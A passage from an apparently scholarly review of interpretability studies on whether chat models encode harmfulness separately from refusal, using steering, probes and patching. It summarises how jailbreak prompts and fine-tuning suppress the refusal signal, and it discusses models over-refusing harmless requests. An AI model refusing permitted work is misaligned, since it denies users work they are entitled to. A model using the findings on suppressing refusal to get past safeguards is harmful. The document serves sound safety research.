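This can happen even if both positions contain both kinds of information. As in the two-coordinate example, harmfulness could dominate the score at one position and refusal at the other. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that harmfulness is still present at the end of the template. Without a safety prompt, some of the models they tested complied with more than half of the harmful questions, yet the representations of harmful and harmless questions remained largely separate at the last input token.

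At the last instruction token, refused harmless requests might resemble accepted harmless ones because of their form or source rather than their harmlessness. AdvBench's harmful requests are commands. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, which includes many questions, and so did some of the accepted ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* raises a similar problem.

That study found refused harmless prompts among answered ones in its plot. But the plot's clusters correspond to types of task, so a refused prompt may be near answered prompts only because they share a task.

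Form and source cannot easily explain the reversal, though, because the refused XSTest prompts had the same wording at both positions and still moved to the other side of the line at the post-instruction token. The comparison between positions is less strict for accepted harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues selected these requests by how the model behaved at each position, and for the last instruction token they used its behavior without the rest of the template. The two positions may therefore involve different harmful requests.

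### Two scores for the same request

Giving each request two scores avoids that problem. Zhao and colleagues averaged the clustering score over all $L$ layers, once at the last instruction token and once at the last post-instruction token:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{inst}},\boldsymbol\mu^{(l)}_{\mathrm{harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{inst}},\boldsymbol\mu^{(l)}_{\mathrm{harmless}})\Big],$$

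$$\Delta_{\mathrm{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{post}},\boldsymbol\mu^{(l)}_{\mathrm{refuse}}) - \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{post}},\boldsymbol\mu^{(l)}_{\mathrm{accept}})\Big].$$

The paper calls these scores the model's "beliefs" about harmfulness and refusal. "Belief" here means closeness to one group of activations rather than another. A positive score does not imply that the model could report the harm if asked, or that it uses the information when it responds.

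In Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together for requests that the model handled correctly, but not for those it handled incorrectly. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores, so by this measure it represented them as harmless but still refused them. Many harmful requests that it accepted had positive harmfulness scores, but some did not, and for those the measure provides no evidence that the model recognized the harm.

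The separation is less clear in the other two models. Zhao and colleagues later used the sign of the harmfulness score to detect harmful requests, a method they call Latent Guard. It flagged 93.9 percent of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted, but only 59.3 percent of those that Llama 3 accepted and 54.6 percent of those that Qwen2 accepted. Either the models did not recognize the unflagged requests as harmful, or they did and the score failed to detect it.

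Each score is also an average over layers, so strong readings in a few layers could make it positive, and the average does not show whether later computation uses those layers. The scores are useful for comparing groups of requests but are weak evidence about any single request.

### What adversarial prompts change

The two scores can be used to revisit the question Zou and colleagues asked about Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of adversarial prompt: strings of apparently meaningless text added after the request, rewordings meant to persuade the model, and templates that place the request inside an invented scenario.

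Added strings, constructed scenarios and persuasion all generally lowered the refusal score. With added strings and constructed scenarios, the refusal score usually fell below zero, while the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness score itself below zero. An adversarial prompt can thus succeed in at least two ways, by suppressing refusal alone or by also making the request look harmless on this measure. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests resembled the first way, since it left the harmfulness score almost unchanged.

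The result for added strings fits the earlier suggestion that Zou's and Arditi's groups were measuring different signals.

The conclusion should be no stronger than the paper's, which is that "some" methods leave the harmfulness reading in place. The slides by Zhao and colleagues omit "some" and say that models identify the adversarial prompts as harmful but decide not to refuse them. The reading is also less reliable for these prompts than for ordinary requests. When a string follows the request, the last instruction token belongs to the string. Persuasive rewordings are long and unlike the short requests that define the harmful group, so a low score could reflect their style as well as a change in how the model represents the harm.

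### Both directions can cause refusals

The clustering results are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues tested for causal effects by turning the averages into steering directions. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the mean activation for refused requests minus the mean for accepted ones, taken at the last post-instruction token. They added one direction at a time to the activations of harmless requests, at a single layer.

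In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where it made the model refuse 94 percent of harmless requests. The refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it made the model refuse all of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use the harmfulness signal in deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal is not always enough on its own. The harmfulness direction's earlier best layer in Llama 3 fits that account, though a two-layer gap in one model is weak evidence that the model uses the signals in that order.

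The two directions also differ considerably, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that the average alignment between the activations of new requests and the refusal direction was 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones.

By that standard, 0.1 is low but not negligible, about a third of the way from the average for accepted requests to the average for refused ones. The comparison is imperfect because 0.1 is the similarity between two directions, while the averages are similarities between an activation and a direction. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the number in Llama 2's activations, would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The two directions therefore probably share something, although this baseline is rough because real activations are far from random.

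Even a similarity of zero would not prove that the model has two signals. Attention transforms a vector as it moves information from one position to another. If a model copied one signal from the last instruction token to the post-instruction tokens, the copy could point in a new direction and still carry the same information. Wollschläger and colleagues had also found perpendicular refusal directions that affected each other in later layers. Researchers could distinguish two signals from two versions of one by using a task in which raising harmfulness and raising refusal should have opposite effects on the reply.

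### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues built such a task by asking the model about a request instead of asking it to carry the request out. The prompt states what the user wants to do and asks whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it could not. They call the task reply inversion because a harmful request, which would ordinarily call for a refusal, here calls for an affirmative answer.

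The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the task with a user who wants to make a cake. Without steering, the model answers "No", because making a cake is harmless. If the harmfulness direction represents harm, adding it should make the request seem harmful and change the answer to "Certainly". If it is only another version of the refusal direction, adding it should push the model toward negative words and leave the answer at "No". Adding the refusal direction should leave the answer at "No" in either case, as long as it does not make the model rate the request as harmful.

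| Direction added | User asks how to make a cake | Model must say whether making a cake could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Can refuse | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | "No" |

The experiments on Qwen2 matched these predictions. When Zhao and colleagues steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, more of the answers changed from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, which the model answers with "Certainly" when unsteered, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

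Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", as did adding the harmfulness direction. This result is simpler to explain if the model has at least two quantities, one that affects its rating of harm and one that affects whether its reply is negative. If both directions instead raised a single quantity, that would explain why both cause refusals of ordinary requests. But then raising and lowering that quantity would both turn "No" into "Certainly", which could happen only if the answer depended on it in some irregular way.

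This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because a push toward particular words cannot explain the harmfulness direction's effects. Adding the direction leads to phrases such as "I cannot" when the model must carry out a request, but to "Certainly" when it must assess the request. These words have opposite meanings, but both are appropriate replies to something harmful. The evidence is clearest in Llama 3, where the direction caused refusals of nearly all ordinary requests and Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern on the inversion task. The direction was less effective at causing refusals in Qwen2, so the evidence from refusals is weaker there.

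The evidence about the refusal direction is less conclusive, because "No" in this task is both the correct assessment of a harmless request and a word typical of refusals. If adding the refusal direction did make the cake seem harmful, the model could still answer "No" because the direction also makes that word more likely. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment than that the refusal direction doesn't change it.

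Answering "No" is also not a refusal in the usual sense. A model that says "No" when asked whether a cake could cause harm has answered the question, whereas refusing would mean declining to assess the request. The refusal direction may therefore encode a tendency toward negative replies, which produces "I cannot" or "No" depending on the question. Consistent with this, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request in the slides also changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as encoding "surface-level refusal signals".

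#### Where the steering was applied

Zhao and colleagues added the two directions at different tokens, which could explain part of the difference in their effects. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, to change only how the model represented the request. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the post-instruction tokens, because it had little effect otherwise.

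A further result from Qwen2 reduces this worry. Adding or subtracting the refusal direction at the instruction tokens alone barely changed the answers, while the harmfulness direction at the same tokens changed the model's assessment. This is less striking than two opposite effects, but it is still a difference between the directions.

Zhao and colleagues also compared token positions. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several positions around the end of the instruction, then added each direction to the same tokens, those before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token was most effective at changing "No" to "Certainly". The prompts and the place of the intervention stayed the same, so the difference in effect must come from where they computed the direction. But a direction taken from the user's text may work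 better on the user's text simply because the model encodes information similarly there.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the wording of the question for each model because models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They attribute this to the weak instruction-following of small models. Alternative wordings asked whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing, whether it conflicted with ethical standards and whether compliance would be harmful. They report similar patterns across these wordings, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the word "harm". But choosing wordings that work could still make the separation look more regular than it is.

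Reply inversion shows that the harmfulness direction affects a model's assessment when it is explicitly asked for one. A model responding to an ordinary request is not asked for that assessment and may decide whether to refuse without using the same information. The ordinary steering results in Llama 3 suggest that this information can affect refusal, but adding a large artificial signal does not show how much the model relies on the signal it normally computes.

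### Kinds of harm

If the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things, they might also vary differently with the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues tested this with CatQA, a dataset that sorts harmful questions into categories such as illegal activity, physical harm and adult content. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category and compared each with the directions for all other categories.

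The harmfulness directions varied more across categories of harm than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for the other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.89. This would be expected if many kinds of harm lead to one response. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* likewise describes refusal directions for harmful requests as highly consistent across tasks.

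However, topic could account for some of the variation. Subtracting harmless requests from requests about hate leaves a difference in subject as well as in harmfulness. The last instruction token is close to the request's content, so a direction taken there may contain more information about the topic than one taken from the template.

To find out whether the differences affect behavior, Zhao and colleagues returned to reply inversion. They took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, for which the correct answer is "Certainly", and subtracted harmfulness directions from different categories. At the best layer for each direction, Qwen2 answered "No" at these rates:

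| Harmfulness direction subtracted | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The direction for adult content worked as well as the one for the requests' own category, so the direction does not have to match the requests' topic exactly. But the average direction worked only about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with a single harmfulness signal for every kind of request. The model may instead have several related signals, some of which overlap.

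Differences between the category directions also matter for the harmfulness scores. Zhao and colleagues took many of the accepted harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers more kinds of harm than the datasets used for the harmful group. If Llama 3 or Qwen2 represents some of those kinds in other directions, a request may score low only because its kind of harm is missing from the group. The category directions are more alike in Llama 2, which is also the model in which the harmfulness score best identified accepted harmful requests.

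The refusal directions may also be similar because of the categories chosen. Joad and colleagues found much lower similarities in Gemma 2 9B, but some of their categories did not concern harm. CatQA contains only harmful questions, which models tend to refuse for similar reasons and in similar words. Refusal directions may therefore be similar across types of harm but differ when a model refuses for reasons other than safety.

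Zhao and colleagues describe their paper as an "existence proof" that models encode harmfulness in a form that can be separated from refusal. They acknowledge that the two may be interleaved and that models may encode them in different ways, and they do not identify which layers or neurons produce either signal. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters because of limited computing resources, and they caution that the findings may not apply to larger ones.

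## Does the separation hold in other models and under stricter controls?

Zhao and colleagues found the separation in three chat models of similar size, mostly by comparing average activations. Other researchers have since looked for it with different methods, and in a larger model, long conversations and a model without attention. Most report some sign of it, but their controls show that part of the original evidence is weaker than it seems.

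### Sorting features into harm and refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. In each layer, they took the ten autoencoder features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They combined these features across layers and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply, which is "I" in a typical refusal.

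They did this separately for seven categories of harmful question that the models usually refuse. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set, and Yeo and colleagues treat these as refusal features. They treat the others as harm features because they think each represents a particular kind of harm, such as violence or drugs.

To test whether the harm features drive the refusal features, they pushed the harm features to strongly negative values and measured how much the refusal features weakened at the post-instruction tokens:

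$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A - A'}{A}.$$

Here $A$ is the activation of the refusal features in a normal run and $A'$ is their activation after the change. The control was the same test with a random set of features 100 times as large.

| Model | Features changed | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
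| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that models encode harm and refusal in separate sets of features and that harm features act on refusal features. This is better evidence that harm features act first than the two-layer gap Zhao and colleagues saw in Llama 3, but it depends on how Yeo and colleagues labeled the features. A feature for harmfulness in general would appear in all seven sets and count as a refusal feature, while a feature for drugs as a topic, harmful or not, would count as a harm feature. The split may therefore be between features common to all harmful requests and features specific to particular subjects.

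The random control also doesn't rule out a more direct effect. Every harm feature came from a pool chosen for its similarity to the refusal direction, so pushing one negative removes something close to that direction. This could weaken the refusal features directly, rather than through the model's recognition of harm. Random features need not be similar to the refusal direction, so a fairer comparison would use features that are as similar to it as the harm features are.

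Requests that the models mishandled are more informative. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models accepted after they had been reworded to look harmless with plainly worded versions that the models refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40 percent weaker in the accepted versions, but the harm features were only 10 percent weaker. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73 percent weaker and the harm features 49 percent weaker. The separation is therefore clear in Llama but less clear in Gemma, whose result resembles the one for persuasion in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

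A probe trained on Llama's full activations, using plain harmful and harmless requests, classed about 97 percent of the accepted rewordings as harmful. This isn't strong support for the separation, because a probe trained on random features classed about 99 percent as harmful. The 97 percent may reflect a tendency to call everything in the test harmful.

### A larger model and longer conversations

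Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The harm direction came from pairs of requests with similar topics and phrasing, such as embezzling an employer's funds and handling them honestly. To measure how well this direction separates the two kinds of request, Reblitz-Richardson used the distance between the group means in standard deviations:

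$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}.$$

The means of the two groups were 5.01 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a cutoff halfway between the means would misclassify about 0.6 percent of requests. The harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 to a refusal direction taken further downstream.

A large $d'$ shows that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. But when the model correctly refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, a pure refusal signal would separate the two groups just as well. The case for two signals in GPT-OSS therefore rests on the low cosine.

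Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied conversations in which an attacker pursues a harmful goal over several turns. They used three published attack methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They derived harmfulness directions from 100 harmful goals, each paired with a benign goal on the same topic so that subtraction would cancel the topic. They tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another dataset, chosen to be unlike the training goals.

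Each direction was evaluated by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen example from one class above one from the other, with 0.5 as chance. Harmfulness directions separated the classes better than refusal-related ones in most settings. Harmful and benign conversations also became easier to tell apart as they went on. Removing the earlier turns, or merging the whole conversation into one message, generally made them harder to tell apart, so the signal depended on more than the latest message.

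The refusal-related direction in this study is only a proxy. Husieva and Alvarez computed it from successful minus failed attacks, but an attack can fail without a refusal, for example because the model gives a harmless answer. Both sides of that contrast also involve harmful goals, so the direction would not necessarily separate harmful conversations from benign ones. The way the contrast was built could explain the direction's weaker performance.

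The harmfulness signal could also grow without the model developing a judgment. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the harmful intent is more explicit in later attack turns, which would make those turns easier to classify from their text alone. They call their analysis correlational because they did not intervene on either direction.

### Why a low cosine proves little

Both of these studies cite a low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions as evidence of separation, as Zhao and colleagues did. But two directions can have a low cosine and still give the same reading on every activation a model produces. Suppose that every activation has two equal coordinates, $(t,t)$. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero, but reading any activation along either one gives $t$.

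Whether two readings disagree depends on how the activations vary as well as on the angle between the directions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between readings along $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbf{a}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{a}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{a}}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{b}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{b}}}.$$

This equals the cosine only when $\Sigma$ has the same variance in every direction, and real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Only requests on which the readings differ can show that they carry different information.

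The cosine also depends on where researchers take the directions. In GPT-OSS, it covers almost the whole range from perpendicular to identical:

| Position of the refusal direction | Cosine with the harm direction |
|---|---|
| Downstream of the request | 0.16 |
| In the written reasoning | 0.49 |
| At the last instruction token | 0.977 |

Reblitz-Richardson calls the cosine at the instruction token close to tautological, because the two directions there come from overlapping contrasts. The low cosine is open to the earlier objection that one signal can point in different directions at different positions. *HARC* also reports that the cosine changes with depth in Llama 3.1 8B, peaking around layer 12 and falling in the late layers.

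A low cosine doesn't prove that two signals are distinct, because two directions for the same property can also have a low cosine. Husieva and Alvarez computed a separate harmfulness direction for each attack method. The directions had low to moderate similarity to one another, but they distinguished harmful from benign conversations about equally well.

The choice of prompts also matters. Joad and colleagues found that the similarity between refusals of harmless and harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B changed almost fourfold depending on the set of prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports a similarity of 0.41 for the same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B.

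#### What to compare a cosine with

A cosine needs a baseline, and the right baseline depends on the position. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively use with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. If the variance is spread evenly over $n$ axes and is zero elsewhere, the ratio is $n$. Near the end of the chat template, where the model is about to reply, the ratio was only about 9 to 15 in the four models tested.

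With so few dimensions in use, unrelated directions often overlap by chance. At that position in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, a cosine similarity had to exceed 0.41 to be higher than 95 percent of random comparisons. If directions were spread evenly over all the model's coordinates, the chance level would be about 0.012. The 0.02 baseline used earlier for Llama 2 also assumed an even spread, so it may be far too low. If it is, the similarity of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions could be due to chance.

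A single coordinate can also dominate the cosine between two directions. One coordinate accounts for 59 percent of the activation variance in Qwen2.5 7B and 32 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Reblitz-Richardson therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing directions. In GPT-OSS, this lowered the cosine within the written reasoning from 0.57 to 0.49.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. At every layer, the control prompts were more similar to each other than the refused prompts were. High raw similarity between refused prompts is therefore poor evidence that they share a refusal signal.

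Noise in the estimates lowers a cosine as well. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the reliabilities of two estimated directions, then roughly

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_a r_b}.$$

If two estimates of the same direction each have a reliability of 0.25, noise lowers their expected cosine to 0.25. Researchers can measure reliability by splitting the prompts in half and comparing the directions computed from each half. Reblitz-Richardson did this for refusal directions computed from 400 prompts of each kind and found a reliability of 0.99. Noise was therefore not a concern there, but it is a greater concern for directions computed from refused harmless requests.

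### Matching the words

The usual harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording and source, and a probe can learn those differences instead of harm. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* provides an example. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis, to perform on harmless, alarming or harmful text. They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from refusals of legitimate tasks. Since the model refused in both cases, a successful probe might seem to detect harm independently of refusal.

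The probe was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, where the model has done so little computation that it is unlikely to have assessed the request. The researchers warn that the probe may have detected the differences in wording and source dataset between the harmful instructions and the legitimate tasks.

They also ablated the standard refusal direction, which reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent but had less effect on over-refusals. This suggests that the two kinds of refusal do not depend on exactly the same signal. However, the direction was derived from refused harmful requests, so it would probably fit those better anyway.

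Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, controlled wording more tightly. They studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that updates a running state at each token instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. In their test, harmful and benign prompts shared sentence templates and named actions of matched length. A probe using only surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on the output of the model's state-updating block scored 0.99.

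Probes could also detect harm in five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. Base models have not had the chat training that teaches refusal, so these probes are less likely to have been detecting a decision to refuse.

Bosco and Srinivasan's study shows that a probe can detect harm in Falcon-Mamba, but not that the model encodes refusal separately. The direction they call the refusal direction comes from the usual contrast, which mixes harm with refusal. Amplifying the probe's own direction failed to control refusal, although that direction detected harm well. This might mean the signals are separate, but it could also happen because a probe's weights compensate for noise that the coordinates share, and so can point away from the signal they detect.

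A single word can affect refusal even when the rest of the request stays the same. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests 96 prompts with each of 24 word pairs, made up of an alarming word and a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". In another test, on 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B did not refuse consistently, inserting an alarming word raised the average refusal rate by 18 to 32 percentage points, depending on the word's position. If refused prompts contain more alarming words than accepted ones, a refusal direction computed from the two groups will partly encode vocabulary.

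Harmless prompts that models refuse often contain alarming words. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and alarming words independently and concluded that over-refusals had exaggerated the separation between harm and refusal. Alarming words could also explain part of the separation that Zhao and colleagues measured, since their refused harmless prompts came from XSTest. This problem is less likely to affect their accepted harmful requests or reply inversion, which changes the activations but not the words.

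### Repeating reply inversion

Reply inversion was the strongest evidence in the original study, so its replication matters most. Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction while a model judged requests and counted how many judgments reversed. In Qwen2.5-14B, 33 percent did. In Llama 3.1 8B, 23 percent reversed in an initial test, but none did in a stricter test that gave the steering vectors equal length and included random directions for comparison. In the stricter test, the harm direction pushed the replies toward "safe".

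Equal length matters because a difference in means has whatever length the data give it. Zhao and colleagues added their directions at their original lengths, so one direction could have had a larger effect simply because it was longer. Matched-norm steering removes this difference by scaling every direction to length one and adding the same amount $c$ of each:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{u}},$$

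where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction under test and $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is random. The effect specific to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the share of answers it changes minus the share that random directions change.

A comparison with random directions is needed because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. A disrupted model that chose between two answers at random would change half of its answers, so a rate of 33 percent is not high enough to rule out disruption by itself. The paper gives no random-direction result alongside the figure for Qwen, although its causal claim now depends on that model.

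The failure in Llama 3.1 does not refute the original result in Llama 3, because the models are different versions and Zhao and colleagues had tailored the question to each model they tested. The equal-length push might also have been too weak. Reblitz-Richardson thinks the size of the steering vector explains an earlier failure to find any effect. But a weak push alone would not explain why the replies moved toward "safe". For now, the causal evidence from reply inversion is less general than the original paper suggested.

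### Testing on new data

Even when the wording within a dataset is matched, a direction may not work outside it, because it may fit features that other collections of harmful requests lack. When Bosco and Srinivasan held out the hardest category of XSTest, their probe's AUROC in Falcon-Mamba fell to 0.78.

Studies differ in how far they guard against this. Husieva and Alvarez tested their directions on goals from a different dataset. *Which Words a Model Fears* divides its prompts and its words into four groups each, and computes the direction for each test from prompts and words outside the tested groups. In these tests, the alarming word moved the activations in the expected direction 95 percent of the time. Yeo and colleagues instead selected features on the same prompts they used to compare selection methods, because they wanted to find what caused refusal in those prompts rather than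 build a detector for new ones.

A convincing version of reply inversion would combine these precautions. Researchers would compute the harmfulness and refusal directions from requests with matched wording, then add equal amounts of each, and of random directions, to requests from another dataset. In all the wordings that Zhao and colleagues describe, an affirmative answer indicates harm, so half the questions would need to ask whether a request is safe instead. A direction that represents harm should push the answer toward "yes" when the question is whether the request is harmful and toward "no" when the question is whether it is safe, while a direction that merely favors negative replies should push toward "no" on both.

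## What information does the refusal decision use?

A model may represent both whether a request is harmful and whether the conduct in question is right or wrong, and it may use all of this information or only a small part when it decides whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this mainly in OLMo-3-7B. Ai2 has released copies of this model from many stages of its training, so researchers can follow how moral content and refusal develop.

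### What each stage of training contributes

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text, and post-training turns it into a chat model. To find moral content, Reblitz-Richardson contrasted morally loaded texts with neutral ones in three datasets, which gave three directions that span a three-dimensional moral subspace. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace's cosine similarity to its fully trained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757 with the base model's, and later stages barely moved it.

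The refusal direction changed much more. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the chat model's refusal direction. Matched random directions rarely exceeded 0.070, so the base model has a weak precursor to the refusal direction. This precursor came no closer to the chat model's refusal direction over 13 late pretraining checkpoints.

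The fair comparison for the similarity of 0.155 is 0.757, which is still much higher. The paper uses 0.999, but that figure compares two points within pretraining, while 0.155 compares the model before and after post-training. Reblitz-Richardson also measured moral content across the text itself but refusal at a chat-template token, which probably meant little to the base model. This could explain some of the low similarity.

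Arditi and colleagues had concluded instead that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists in the base model. They compared the refusal directions of chat models such as Llama 3 8B with the activations of the corresponding base models. The activations were similar to these directions on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones.

Both results can be right. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the base model's difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ the chat model's refusal direction. Along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the averages of the two groups differ by

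$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{d} = \lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\cos(\mathbf{d},\hat{\mathbf{r}}).$$

With a cosine of 0.155, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the chat model's direction is still 15.5 percent of the total distance between them. That is enough to tell the two groups apart if activations vary little along that direction. A refusal direction can therefore pick out harmful prompts in the base model even if post-training created most of that direction.

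Two other studies found that post-training changes the refusal direction substantially. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the base model's refusal direction transferred only to a limited degree when used to steer post-trained models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each. Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training on written reasoning about safety gave the most distinct direction. Differences in data may explain part of the result, since preference optimization used 11,179 prompts and the other two methods used 20,000.

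### Patching matched requests

Interchange patching tests which information affects refusal, which comparing directions across training does not show. The method copies activations between runs on two matched requests, such as the pair about embezzling an employer's funds or managing them honestly, and measures how the outcome changes. Copying only part of the activations shows how much of the change that part can produce.

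If $\mathbf{x}_A$ and $\mathbf{x}_B$ are the activations for the two requests, and $P_k$ keeps only the component inside a chosen $k$-dimensional subspace, the patched activation is

$$\mathbf{x}_A' = \mathbf{x}_A + P_k(\mathbf{x}_B-\mathbf{x}_A).$$

The transfer fraction compares the effect of this partial patch with the effect of copying everything:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change in the outcome from the partial patch}}{\text{change in the outcome from the full patch}}.$$

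Reblitz-Richardson measured two outcomes near the end of the chat template. One was the projection onto the refusal direction. The other was the projection onto a judgment direction, computed from the activations that precede approving and disapproving moral judgments. In the first 23 pairs, the patches changed the refusal projection as follows:

| Part copied from the matched request | Change in refusal projection | Fraction of full effect |
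|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.0833 | 1.00 |
| Three-dimensional moral subspace | −0.0282 | 0.34 |
| Everything outside that subspace | −0.0636 | 0.76 |
| Harm direction alone | −0.0261 | 0.31 |
| Three random dimensions | −0.0005 | 0.01 |

A fraction of 0.34 means that the moral subspace alone can produce about a third of the change in this internal measurement, not that moral content causes a third of the model's refusals. The random patch had almost no effect, so the result depends on which three dimensions are copied.

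### Moral content and refusal in OLMo

The main experiment enlarged the patched moral subspace step by step. It used a separate set of up to 16 moral dimensions, ordered by how much the contrast between moral and neutral texts varied along them. Reblitz-Richardson added 19 new pairs to the original 23 and obtained these fractions:

| Moral dimensions copied | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
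|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Copying more dimensions of moral content kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. The harm direction alone transferred 0.33 of the refusal effect, somewhat more than the moral subspace did at any size. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal signal depends on harm and only a little on the other moral content that affects the model's judgments.

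This explains only part of the refusal signal. Even with 16 moral dimensions, about 76 percent of the effect comes from outside the moral subspace, and the harm direction accounts for about a third of the total. The experiment does not identify the rest, but some of it may come from remaining differences between matched requests, both in their words and in what they ask for.

It is also uncertain how much of the moral subspace's effect comes from harm. The paper attributes almost all of it to harm because the harm direction and the moral subspace had nearly equal effects in the first 23 pairs. But the harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace, so the two effects could be similar in size without coming from the same information. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the moral subspace, the remainder still changed the refusal projection by −0.0133, nearly half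 the subspace's original effect. This change is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, although its confidence interval excludes zero.

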